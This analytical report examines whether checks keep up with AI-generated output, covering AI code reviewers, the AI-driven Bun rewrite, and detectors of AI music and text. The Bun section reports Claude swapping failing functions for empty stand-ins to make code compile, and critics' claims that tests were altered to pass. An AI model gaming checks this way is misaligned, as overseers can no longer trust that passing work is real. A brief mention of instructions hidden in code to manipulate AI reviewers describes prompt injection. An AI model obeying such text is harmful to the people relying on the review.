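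Tools that run the output depend less on a model's opinion. A program that crashes on a certain input will do so whichever model wrote it and whatever the reviewer thinks. But the tests have to include that input, and a model that forgets leap years when it writes a calendar may also forget to test February 29. Random inputs, or tests written by people or another model, reduce this risk. Most prose can't be run like a program, and the closest equivalent is looking up its sources.

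Monperrus would require several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. He also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in the code to manipulate the agent reading it, a danger human reviewers don't face. If the same trick works on every model in the group, their agreement offers no protection.

### Planting faults to measure recall

An organisation that audits a checker by planting faults, as Naito suggests for human reviewers, has to record them so that it can remove them before anyone uses the items. It also measures recall only on the kinds of fault it thinks to plant. If people in the opening example plant only faults outside the shared blind spot, they will measure a recall of 90%, although the checker's recall on the producer's real faults is 45%.

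Comparing two checkers doesn't reveal a blind spot they share. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software teams can estimate the number of faults the same way, by seeing how many of the faults found by one checker are also found by another. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, and both checkers are blind to the same 500. Each checker finds 450 of the other 500, and 405 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 450 × 450 / 405 = 500, which leaves out the 500 faults in the blind spot.

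Real faults that were discovered later make better test items. An organisation can put the original faulty version back in the queue and see whether its current checkers catch the fault. This works less well if a model's training data included a description of the fault, and it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

To measure the overlap, researchers could collect such faults from several current producers and have every model check all of them, as in *Verification Mirage*. The models should be about equally capable, which Song's reviewers were not, and should receive the same evidence. The most useful figure would be the share of each producer's outputs that are faulty but pass every checker. In the opening example, it is 2.5%, or 25,000 of every million outputs. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether this share falls as fast as volume grows, or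 whether models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, as Kim and Goel and their colleagues found.

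## How automated code review has performed

Tests with planted faults show what a checker misses under controlled conditions. Software companies have now also run AI reviewers on millions of real code changes. Their records show in detail what the reviewers flag and how developers respond, but much less about the faults they miss. Most of the figures come from companies that built the reviewers.

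### Access to the whole project

Early AI reviewers usually saw only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but many faults lie in how a change interacts with the rest of the program. For example, if a programmer makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, the diff looks fine, but invoicing code in another file that still expects dollars will bill customers a hundred times too much. A reviewer would have to open that file to notice the error.

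Trębacz and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's reviewer access to all of the project's files and let it run code. It can find every place that uses the function and check possible problems by running the program. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

Checking other files reduces false alarms because another file often resolves a suspected problem. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, whose Copilot tools review code. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. A second found that a file outside the proposed change already handled missing products, so Copilot dropped the warning. But GitHub also found that better tools at first made its reviewer worse, and it had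 to reorganise the agents' work around evidence from the change under review.

### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

OpenAI's reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. It applies the formula given earlier for the value of a comment. Rearranged, the formula says that a comment is worth making if its probability of being right is greater than

(cost of human checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

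With the costs in the earlier example ($50 to check, $20 for a false alarm and $200 saved), the threshold is 32%. For a bug that would cost $5,000, it drops to 1.4%, so the reviewer should report even an unlikely bug. For a spelling mistake that costs $10, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should not report it even when certain. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in someone's private research notebook. Teams can also give the reviewer their own guidelines, since a payment system needs more scrutiny than a notebook.

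False alarms also lead developers to stop using a tool, which the formula doesn't include. Suppose one reviewer finds 90 of 100 faults, but developers have learned to ignore half of its comments and fix 45. Another finds only 70, but developers act on 90% of its comments and fix 63. Trębacz and colleagues accepted modestly lower recall for this reason, and describe the balance they chose as an opinionated guess.

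### What developers did with the comments

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling every change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors edited their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive.

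An edit is only a rough sign that a comment was right. Some authors make a harmless edit to satisfy the tool, and others dismiss a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did before spending an hour on it. The gap of seven percentage points is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on AI-written code, people may care less about code they didn't write, or they may give agents different kinds of work. Microsoft warns about that last possibility in its own data, because people chose which tasks to give the coding agent. The agent's proposed changes succeeded 67.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's human developers.

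The 46% and 53% figures cover only changes that got a comment, and 64 of every 100 changes the agent wrote passed without one. Whether checking can keep pace depends mostly on how many of those 64 had a fault, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

### A smaller budget per change

An OpenAI experiment comes closest to measuring recall. Trębacz and colleagues started with faults that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged in changes to OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. They had a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, review the same changes with different token budgets and counted how many of those faults it found.

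Even on a small budget, the reviewer found many of the severe faults. But it consistently found a larger share of the known faults in human-written code than in AI-written code, and as the budget shrank, that share fell faster for AI-written code. An organisation that spends less on each change to cover more of them would therefore lose the most recall on AI-written code, which is the kind growing fastest.

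The test set contains only faults that an earlier reviewer found and people confirmed. Suppose the code has 100 faults, 60 of them in the test set, and the newer model finds 48 of those 60. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 48%, if it finds none of the other 40, to 88%, if it finds them all. True recall could plausibly be near the low end, because successive models from one company may miss the same faults.

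The experiment may also underestimate the benefit of large budgets. If the reviewer reports a new fault when it has more time, that finding doesn't count, because nobody has established whether it is correct.

### Reviewers at Anthropic, Cloudflare and GitHub

Anthropic introduced its review tool in March 2026, after code output per engineer had tripled in a year and reviewers were only skimming many changes. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't count any doubtful findings they ignored without marking. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The tool has the same weakness as OpenAI's, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who objected that Claude would be reviewing its own code.

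The tool found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines, and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 per 1,000 in the small ones. The rate may be lower in large changes because they contain more routine code or because the tool misses more issues in them, and Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell which.

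Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, built a much cheaper reviewer. The company says its developers went from submitting about 5,600 changes a week to more than 8,700 after adopting AI tools. Up to seven AI reviewers examine each change, each specialising in an area such as security or speed, and a coordinating model removes duplicate and doubtful findings. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes in 30 days. The median review took under four minutes and cost 98 cents.

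Reviewing each change cost about $3.25 in total, because the system reviewed the code again after authors revised it. That would pay a human reviewer who earns $60 an hour for just over three minutes.

People overrode Cloudflare's reviewer only 288 times, or on 0.6% of changes, which is the figure the company is proudest of. But developers seldom had anything to override, because the reviewer leans towards approval and never blocks a change over a single warning. Dividing the 288 by the number of changes the system blocked would be more informative, but Cloudflare doesn't give that number.

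Help Net Security reports estimates of recall for GitHub's reviewer, which comes in three versions.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers per change | 4, which vote | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 8, plus one that checks their findings |
| Share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

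If every change had exactly one fault, moving from Lite to Balanced would cost about $25 for each additional fault found, and moving from Balanced to Max would cost about $110. Both upgrades would save money if each missed fault cost $200. But Max costs more than 40 times as much as Lite and misses a third of the faults. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal changes and the other two on 1.4 million changes that included outside ones.

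Combining models from different companies helped about as much as upgrading to the next version of a model. In a test on 219 code changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using a single model.

In GitHub's tests, 75% of the Balanced version's comments pointed to real issues. Anthropic reported that under 1% of its own were marked incorrect, and half of OpenAI's comments led to an edit. These results can't be ranked against each other because each company measured something different.

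People also need time to confirm what automated tools find. Help Net Security describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 312 possible vulnerabilities. Validating them took about 80 more hours, or roughly 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In 2026 some companies merged more AI-written code at once than anyone could reasonably read. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025 and uses it in its coding tool, Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000. One engineer, Sumner, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude running at once.

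The translation added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read them, which is more than a working year. Sumner relied mainly on three other checks:

- The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of memory error outright. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed.
- Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the diff and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. They caught memory errors that the compiler had accepted.
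- Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million individual checks. Its authors had written it in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and the new version.

Willison calls the test suite a crucial factor in making the rewrite possible. It let the agents check, for almost any feature, whether the new program behaved like the old one, without a person having to specify that behavior.

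However, code can pass a mechanical check without doing its job. When told to make the code compile, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner had the AI reviewers reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Much of the human effort went into verifying the automated checks. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and also compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

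Every test passed on all six platforms before the merge, but the new version still had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs such an instruction, but Rust removes the whole check from the version users receive, so a feature that worked for developers failed for users. Another regression came from a temporary number Claude had left in the code, which cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

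The team has fixed all 19 and has since run Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes. The new version also removes 128 bugs found in the old one, so Bun may well have fewer faults than before the rewrite. But the figure of 19 counts only the regressions known in July, when the new version was available only as a preview and inside Claude Code.

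According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, some critics also said that the project had altered tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't settle whether anyone weakened one. On July 27, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a regular release. In the previous 18 days, the number of open changes proposed by the project's AI agent had risen from 1,277 to 2,475, or by about 67 a day. Some of these may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, but somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

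### Ports and new programs

GitHub replaced its program more gradually, moving the software that runs Copilot's agents to Rust and producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team split the work into 128 proposed changes, used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Users could therefore run into faults in each release before the next part followed.

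Splitting the work into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. The 128 changes average 6,250 lines each, which would take about 16 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Reading everything would have occupied three or four people full-time for the whole project. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

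Bun and GitHub's software were both ports, so the new program had to behave like an existing one. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou explains that this makes a big difference because a working program contains the solutions to years of users' problems, and a port keeps those solutions and the tests for them. Danjou ported a tool to Rust one command at a time, in more than forty changes and a month of review.

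Software written from scratch has no such model to match. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) describes a web browser of more than a million lines of code that agents at the coding company Cursor built in weeks. It could display Google's home page, but it had many bugs. A maintainer of Servo, another browser engine, called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. A test can show that a page appears on the screen, but not whether programmers will be able to build on the code later.

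Existing tests can replace much of the reading of code when an older program already defines what the new one should do. Everyday changes usually add new behavior, so someone has to decide what the tests should require.

### Intent, design and a clean report

Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders "over $50", and a change to the code applies it to orders of exactly $50 as well. The program runs without errors either way, and only someone who knows what the shop meant can tell whether the change is a bug. Trębacz says a reviewer will always lack some of this knowledge, even with the whole repository, and often can't see the full environment in which the code will run.

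AI reviewers also have trouble judging design. According to Cloudflare, its reviewers often lack the context to tell why engineers built a system in a particular way or whether a change moves it in the right direction. If a change affects three other systems, they can't verify that someone has updated all three. They also have trouble detecting faults that appear only when two events happen in a particular order.

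People could concentrate on intent and design if they didn't have to read every line, but they would have to trust an automated reviewer with the rest. Three engineers at OpenAI used AI agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months, merging an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day. At roughly 670 lines per change, each engineer would need almost six hours a day to read everything.

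A team that trusts an AI reviewer's clean reports too much can end up worse off than it would be without the reviewer. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. A careful person working alone finds 7 of the 10, and an AI reviewer finds 6. If the person stops checking the changes the AI passes, the team catches at most 6.

| | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Careful person alone | 3 |
| AI reviewer, then a person who finds 70% of the rest | 1.2 |
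| AI reviewer, then a person who finds 25% of the rest | 3 |
| AI reviewer, then a person who finds 10% of the rest | 3.6 |

The AI reviewer reduces the number of faults only if people keep finding at least a quarter of those it misses. That may be hard, because the remaining faults may be subtler. Trębacz reported that OpenAI tracks how many issues remain after review as a sign of over-reliance, and that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem.

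### Measuring faults per change

Companies could find out whether automated review reduces faults by following each merged change for a fixed time, such as 90 days. They would record whether anyone had to repair or reverse it, whether it caused an incident, and how serious any incident was. They would also record the size of the change, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and how many minutes people spent reviewing it. OpenAI's report of fewer follow-up repairs lacks these details.

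A falling rate wouldn't on its own show that the AI reviewer was helping, because producers may have improved, developers may have started splitting their work into smaller changes, or people may be looking less hard for faults. To isolate the reviewer's effect, the company could withhold the reviewer's comments on a random half of changes until after the merge, and later compare the two halves. The withheld comments would also show which faults the reviewer had caught but people had missed.

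A large company could run such an experiment. If 2% of changes normally need a repair and the reviewer lowers this to 1.5%, about 11,000 changes in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cloudflare handles that many in about two weeks. A company would probably want to keep the comments on risky changes, such as those to login systems. The result would then apply only to safer changes, and the company would have to test the reviewer on risky ones by putting older faults back through review.

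Both halves would need equally thorough testing afterwards, because faults that nobody looks for won't be counted. The company should also report results separately for human-written and AI-written changes. If the reviewer prevents fewer faults in AI-written code, as OpenAI's budget experiment suggests it might, its average benefit per change will shrink as agents write more of the code.

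## How detection of AI-made content has performed at scale

The music streaming service Deezer has run a detector for AI-generated tracks since January 2025. The number of such tracks it receives has since risen ninefold, and by Deezer's own figures the detector has kept up. Such a detector only has to estimate whether AI made an item, so it can look for traces left by the generator and ignore quality, whereas an AI code reviewer has to judge whether each change works. Whether detectors could also keep up with AI-generated essays or news articles depends on how they work and on what happens to the people they wrongly flag.

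### Classifiers, probabilities and watermarks

In *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...*, the statistician Ambuj Tewari (2025) divides detectors of AI text into three types.

Developers train a classifier on texts they know people wrote and texts they know AI wrote, so that it learns to tell the two apart. It can then classify a new text even if nobody knows which model might have written it. It is less accurate on texts unlike its training examples, which go out of date whenever a company releases a new model.

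Other detectors use a language model's own probabilities. A model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and mostly picks likely ones when it writes. If it assigns a very high probability to nearly every word of an essay, it may have written the essay. DetectGPT makes many slightly reworded versions of a text and compares their probabilities with the original's, because rewording tends to make a model's own writing less probable. These methods work best with access to the suspected model, which companies often don't give. They can also mislabel a famous speech as AI-written, since a model that has memorised the speech assigns a high probability to every word.

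A watermark is a pattern that an AI system is designed to add to its output. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) outlines a scheme in which a rule sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each word, and the model favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. Suppose half of all words are green. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, and would reach 140 by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In a 20-word text, a person would reach the same proportion (14 green words) by chance about 6% of the time.

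The false positive rate of a watermark check can be calculated without a collection of examples. But the check works only for systems whose makers add a watermark and let others look for it, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### Short texts and long ones

In 2023 researchers worked out what even a perfect detector could achieve. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, based their limit on the total variation distance between AI and human writing. This distance is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector,

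recall ≤ false positive rate + distance

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Even the best possible detector would score a random AI text above a random human one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that plagiarism checks should wrongly flag less than 1% of human texts and catch more than 90% of AI texts, which requires a distance above 0.89. In their experiments, the distance shrank as language models became more advanced.

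However, this limit applies to a single sample, and Chakraborty and colleagues showed that it is much easier to tell whether a source is AI or human with several samples from it. Suppose 55% of AI sentences have some trait, such as a particular rhythm, and 45% of human sentences do. A detector that judges by one sentence is right 55% of the time. If the sentences are independent, it is right about 84% of the time with 100 of them and 95% with 270. If the difference between AI and human writing halves, the detector needs four times as many sentences to be as accurate.

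When Chakraborty and colleagues compared AI and human texts using six-word sequences instead of single words, their estimate of the best possible detector's score rose from 58% to 97%. The 97% figure is probably too high. Few six-word sequences occur twice in a thousand passages, so even two sets of human texts would seem to have little in common. But real detectors also improved, from around 50% to 90%, as the texts got longer.

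These experiments used old models, and the distance may be smaller for current ones. The effect of length should still hold, and it helps explain why music is a favourable case for detection. A three-minute recording at the usual quality contains nearly 8 million numbers per channel, so even a very faint trace can add up to strong evidence, whereas a teacher may have only one 800-word essay to check.

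### Ninety thousand tracks a day at Deezer

Deezer counts tracks that its detector judges to be entirely AI-generated. These are usually made with a service such as Suno or Udio, which turns a written prompt into a song. The table combines figures from Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

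| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | |

Nearly all of the growth up to April came from AI, since the number of other tracks hardly changed.

The detector looks for traces that music generators leave in their output. These generators typically compose in a compressed format and then expand the result into sound. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, proves that a common type of expanding layer leaves small peaks in the sound's frequency spectrum. People usually can't hear the peaks, but a program can find them whatever the style of the music.

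Looking for these peaks takes little computing. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar, in *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, that plain signal processing was enough for most generators, without a big AI model. The published version of the method has about 4,000 parameters, while a large neural network for the same task can have 88 million. According to Deezer's *Detect AI music*, the production system handles more than 150,000 deliveries a day.

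Deezer also doesn't need a person to approve each flag. It automatically leaves flagged tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and labels the albums they are on. If a person had to spend five minutes on each of 90,000 flags a day, Deezer would need 7,500 hours of review daily, or more than 900 full-time reviewers.

AI tracks make up about half of uploads to Deezer but only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated them to collect royalties, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than 0.5% of all plays.

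Deezer credits its exclusion of AI tracks for the low figure, but most new songs attract few listeners anyway. A fair test would compare similar AI tracks with and without exclusion. AI music may spread further on other services. Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that in October 2026, 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. However, that share includes people with only one such track in a library of thousands.

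### What the counts leave out

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 of each arriving a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones. These error rates are excellent if they hold for the music Deezer actually receives.

Miss rates are also hard to confirm from outside the company. When Deezer (2026) launched a free playlist scanner, it called the miss rate an estimate, and it hasn't said which tracks the estimate is based on. A company can measure misses only on tracks it already knows are AI-generated. An undetected AI track is counted as human music, which lowers the reported AI share and isn't recorded as an error.

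If a tenth of AI tracks came from a generator that Deezer's detector couldn't recognise, and it caught 99.8% of the rest, Deezer would still report 90,000 AI tracks a day. The real number would be about 100,200, and the detector would miss 10,200 a day instead of the 180 it would miss if it recognised every generator. AI music's share of plays is also uncertain, because an undetected AI song stays in the recommendations and its plays count as plays of human music.

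One of Deezer's figures suggests that it has found some AI tracks late. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had tagged 13.4 million in 2025. Even at 90,000 a day, the next eight months would add only 22 million, for a total of about 35 million. Deezer doesn't explain the other 7 million. Some may be older tracks that the detector found when it rescanned the catalogue, or Deezer may have changed how it counts.

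If Deezer does rescan old tracks, it can correct earlier misses with a newer detector. Rescanning is practical for a platform because each check takes little effort, whereas a university could hardly re-examine the work behind every degree it has awarded.

### New generators and unfamiliar human music

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), a paper by Deezer researchers, warns that high accuracy in a test can be misleading. The researchers passed 25,000 human recordings through the sound-producing parts of several music generators. The copies had the same melodies, genres and file quality as the originals, so a detector could tell them apart only by finding traces of the generator. A simple neural network did so with 99.8% accuracy.

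Afchar and colleagues then trained a detector on the output of one sound-producing part at a time and tested it on the others. It generally recognised output from the same system under different settings, but it caught almost nothing from a different family of systems. The detector had apparently learned to label a track human whenever it found no trace it knew. Retraining it on examples from the new system restored its accuracy. The researchers compare this retraining to updating antivirus software, and expect that there will always be some generator the detector hasn't seen.

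Deezer can add a generator to its detector once it has examples of that generator's output, and it reports progress on detecting AI music without such examples. How quickly it adds new generators matters more than the published miss rate. If a new generator produced 5% of AI uploads and the detector missed all of its tracks for 30 days, 135,000 tracks would get through. At the published rate of 2 in 1,000, the detector would miss 5,400 of all AI uploads in the same period.

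The most extensive independent test so far is by Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*. They trained nine detectors on human music and the output of ten generators, then retrained them with one generator left out at a time to see whether they would recognise it. They also tried the fully trained detectors on 8,672 human tracks from a separate archive, all uploaded before 2010. Here are the results for four of the nine:

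| | AI tracks missed, all generators known | AI tracks missed, hardest new generator | Human tracks flagged, familiar source | Human tracks flagged, separate archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 97.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 96.0% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| AST | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | Over 40% |

ResNet18 caught almost every track from generators absent from its training data, but it also flagged more than 40% of the human tracks from the separate archive. It may have learned what the human recordings in its training data sounded like and treated anything else as AI. Deezer's method wrongly flagged the fewest archive tracks but missed nearly everything from some new generators. A fair comparison of the two therefore needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

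The first row covers the published method, which is only one component of the detector Deezer uses. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues say in *AI-Music Detection*, the page that accompanies their code, that the production system has several further layers. Liu and colleagues also judged ten-second excerpts, although longer ones improved the results.

The benchmark also included two commercial detectors that had not trained on its music. Ircam Amplify caught all of the Suno tracks but missed 93% of those from the generator Riffusion. Resemble AI, which specialises in fake voices, wrongly flagged 71% of the human tracks as AI-made. An organisation that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own material first. People can also alter AI output to evade detection, and some detectors in the benchmark missed most of the altered tracks.

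### Why spam filters cope

Email is an encouraging precedent because providers have filtered spam automatically for decades, even though sending another million messages costs a spammer almost nothing. Tewari compares trained text classifiers to spam filters, but a spam filter can use much more information than the text.

A mail provider can check the sender first and refuse messages, unread, from servers that have sent a lot of junk. Authentication makes it hard for spammers to impersonate a sender with a good reputation. A bank, for example, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and sign each message with a key. Only the remaining messages need a content classifier, which can be as simple as a program that adds up how typical each word is of spam.

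Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages are spam. If checks on the sender remove 800 of them, a classifier that catches 95% of the remaining 100 lets 5 through. The same classifier on its own would let through 45.

Email recipients also keep spam filters up to date, because most people recognise unwanted mail at a glance and every click on "report spam" gives the provider a new labelled example. Listeners can't do this for AI music. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones in a blind test with three songs. Popular Science's *This free AI music detector will scan through your playlists* notes that Deezer's playlist scanner doesn't reveal which songs it flagged, so users can't correct its verdicts.

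Abuse of music platforms, like spam, can be detected from patterns of bulk activity. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that the real opponents are people who use scripts to generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. These batches, and the fake plays that follow, are signs of abuse that don't depend on how the songs sound. A student who hands in one essay or a writer who sends a magazine one story leaves no such pattern.

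Spam filtering is also easier than detecting AI-made content, because a filter only has to identify unwanted mail, whether or not AI wrote it. An institution that objects to abuse rather than to AI itself can likewise judge the sender's behaviour.

### The price of a false accusation

The harm a detection error does depends on what the detector is used for. A spam filter's mistake puts a message in the wrong folder. A song that Deezer's detector wrongly flags is left out of recommendations until somebody corrects the error, and a student wrongly accused of cheating may lose a degree.

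OpenAI's rule for deciding whether a review comment is worth making applies here too. Without the cost of human checking, and with B for the benefit of a correct flag and H for the harm of a wrong one, the probability that the flag is right has to exceed

H / (H + B)

If the harm of wrongly demoting a song is ten times the benefit of correctly demoting one, at least 91% of the detector's flags must be correct for demotions to do more good than harm. If the ratio for expelling a student is 1,000 to 1, at least 99.9% must be correct.

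If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human essays would flag 45 AI essays and 9 or 10 human ones, so about 83% of its flags would be right. For 99.9% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 21,000 human essays. Even the false-flag rate that Deezer claims for music might not be low enough.

False flags also add up for each student. A student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the false positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research by Liang and others that found detectors biased against non-native English speakers. A detector that misreads a student's style may flag that student repeatedly, so a second flag is only weak evidence that the first was correct.

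An accused student also has trouble proving the detector wrong, as Afchar and colleagues point out, especially when the company that sells it keeps its method secret. Drafts and a conversation about the essay would be better evidence, but both take a teacher's time. A university that punishes students on the score alone will punish some innocent ones, but investigating every flag means relying on human review again. Tewari concludes that institutions can't enforce rules on AI writing with detectors alone.

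In music, too, the consequences of a flag are becoming more serious. Since July 2026, Deezer has deleted AI tracks that were used for fraud or have not been played for six months. These conditions protect most wrongly flagged songs, but not those by obscure musicians, which may go unplayed. A flag makes this more likely because it also removes the song from recommendations. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reports that Tidal, another streaming service, has also begun to use detection to decide who gets paid.

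Deezer says that it reduces errors by tagging albums instead of tracks. Whether this helps depends on how many flagged tracks it takes to tag an album. If one is enough, an album of 12 human-made songs has up to a 12 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly tagged, because each song adds its own risk. If two are needed and errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a million. Deezer describes the tag as meaning that it detected one or more AI-generated tracks, which suggests that one is enough.

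It also doesn't usually tag music that people made with some help from AI. This avoids many disputes, because the question of how much AI is too much has no technical answer. That question would come up constantly with a detector for student essays, since many students use AI to correct their grammar.

### A test on new generators

An independent laboratory could measure how well these detectors keep up by testing them on each new generator in the week of its release, before the detectors' makers have examples to train on. It would repeat the test after one month and after three to see how long each detector takes to catch up.

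The laboratory would have to compare all detectors at the same false positive rate, much as Jabarian and Imas recommend. *MUSEBENCH* let each detector use its own threshold for labelling a track as AI, so a detector could catch more AI tracks by flagging tracks on weaker evidence. The laboratory would set each detector to flag, say, 1 in 10,000 human tracks, then compare how many AI tracks each one catches. It should check the false positive rate on human music from several sources, because AST went from flagging almost no human tracks to flagging a fifth of them when the source changed.

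Confirming such a low rate requires testing 30,000 human-made tracks without a single false alarm, by the sampling calculation given earlier. The archive in *MUSEBENCH* has 8,672 tracks, so even no false alarms there would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,900.

The human tracks should include recent ones, since studios now use software that didn't exist in 2010. But a recent recording may contain AI-made audio, and using a detector to exclude such recordings would also remove any human tracks it mistakes for AI. The laboratory would have to collect recordings that somebody saw being made, or for which the musicians kept their session files. It would need the same kind of evidence for essays, which supervised exams could provide.

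## What happens to human review under overload

A university that investigates every essay its detector flags needs teachers to do it, and a software company needs people to confirm what its AI reviewer reports. If more arrives than they can read, the queue may grow. The institution can see the backlog and hire, automate or limit the inflow. But reviewers can also keep the queue short by approving items they have barely read. An approval after ten seconds looks the same in the records as one after an hour, so the institution sees no reason to act.

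### Approving on the strength of passed tests

*The Responsibility Vacuum*, by Romanchuk and Bondar, describes how such nominal review could arise in software. A reviewer with enough time opens each change and works out what it does. As AI agents propose more changes, the reviewer has less time for each one. Seeing that the automated tests have passed takes only a second, so the reviewer comes to rely on that and stops reading the code. The company still requires the approval and records who gave it, but nobody with the authority to approve the change understands it.

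Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that review stops working altogether once the load passes some threshold, and that adding automated tests lowers this threshold because reviewers get more test results to rely on but no more time. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Even if they are right about reviewers, adding tests can still reduce the number of faults that get through. Suppose tests catch 50 of 100 faults and reviewers catch 40% of the rest, so that 30 get through. If better tests catch 70, and reviewers who now rely on them catch only 10% of the rest, 27 get through.

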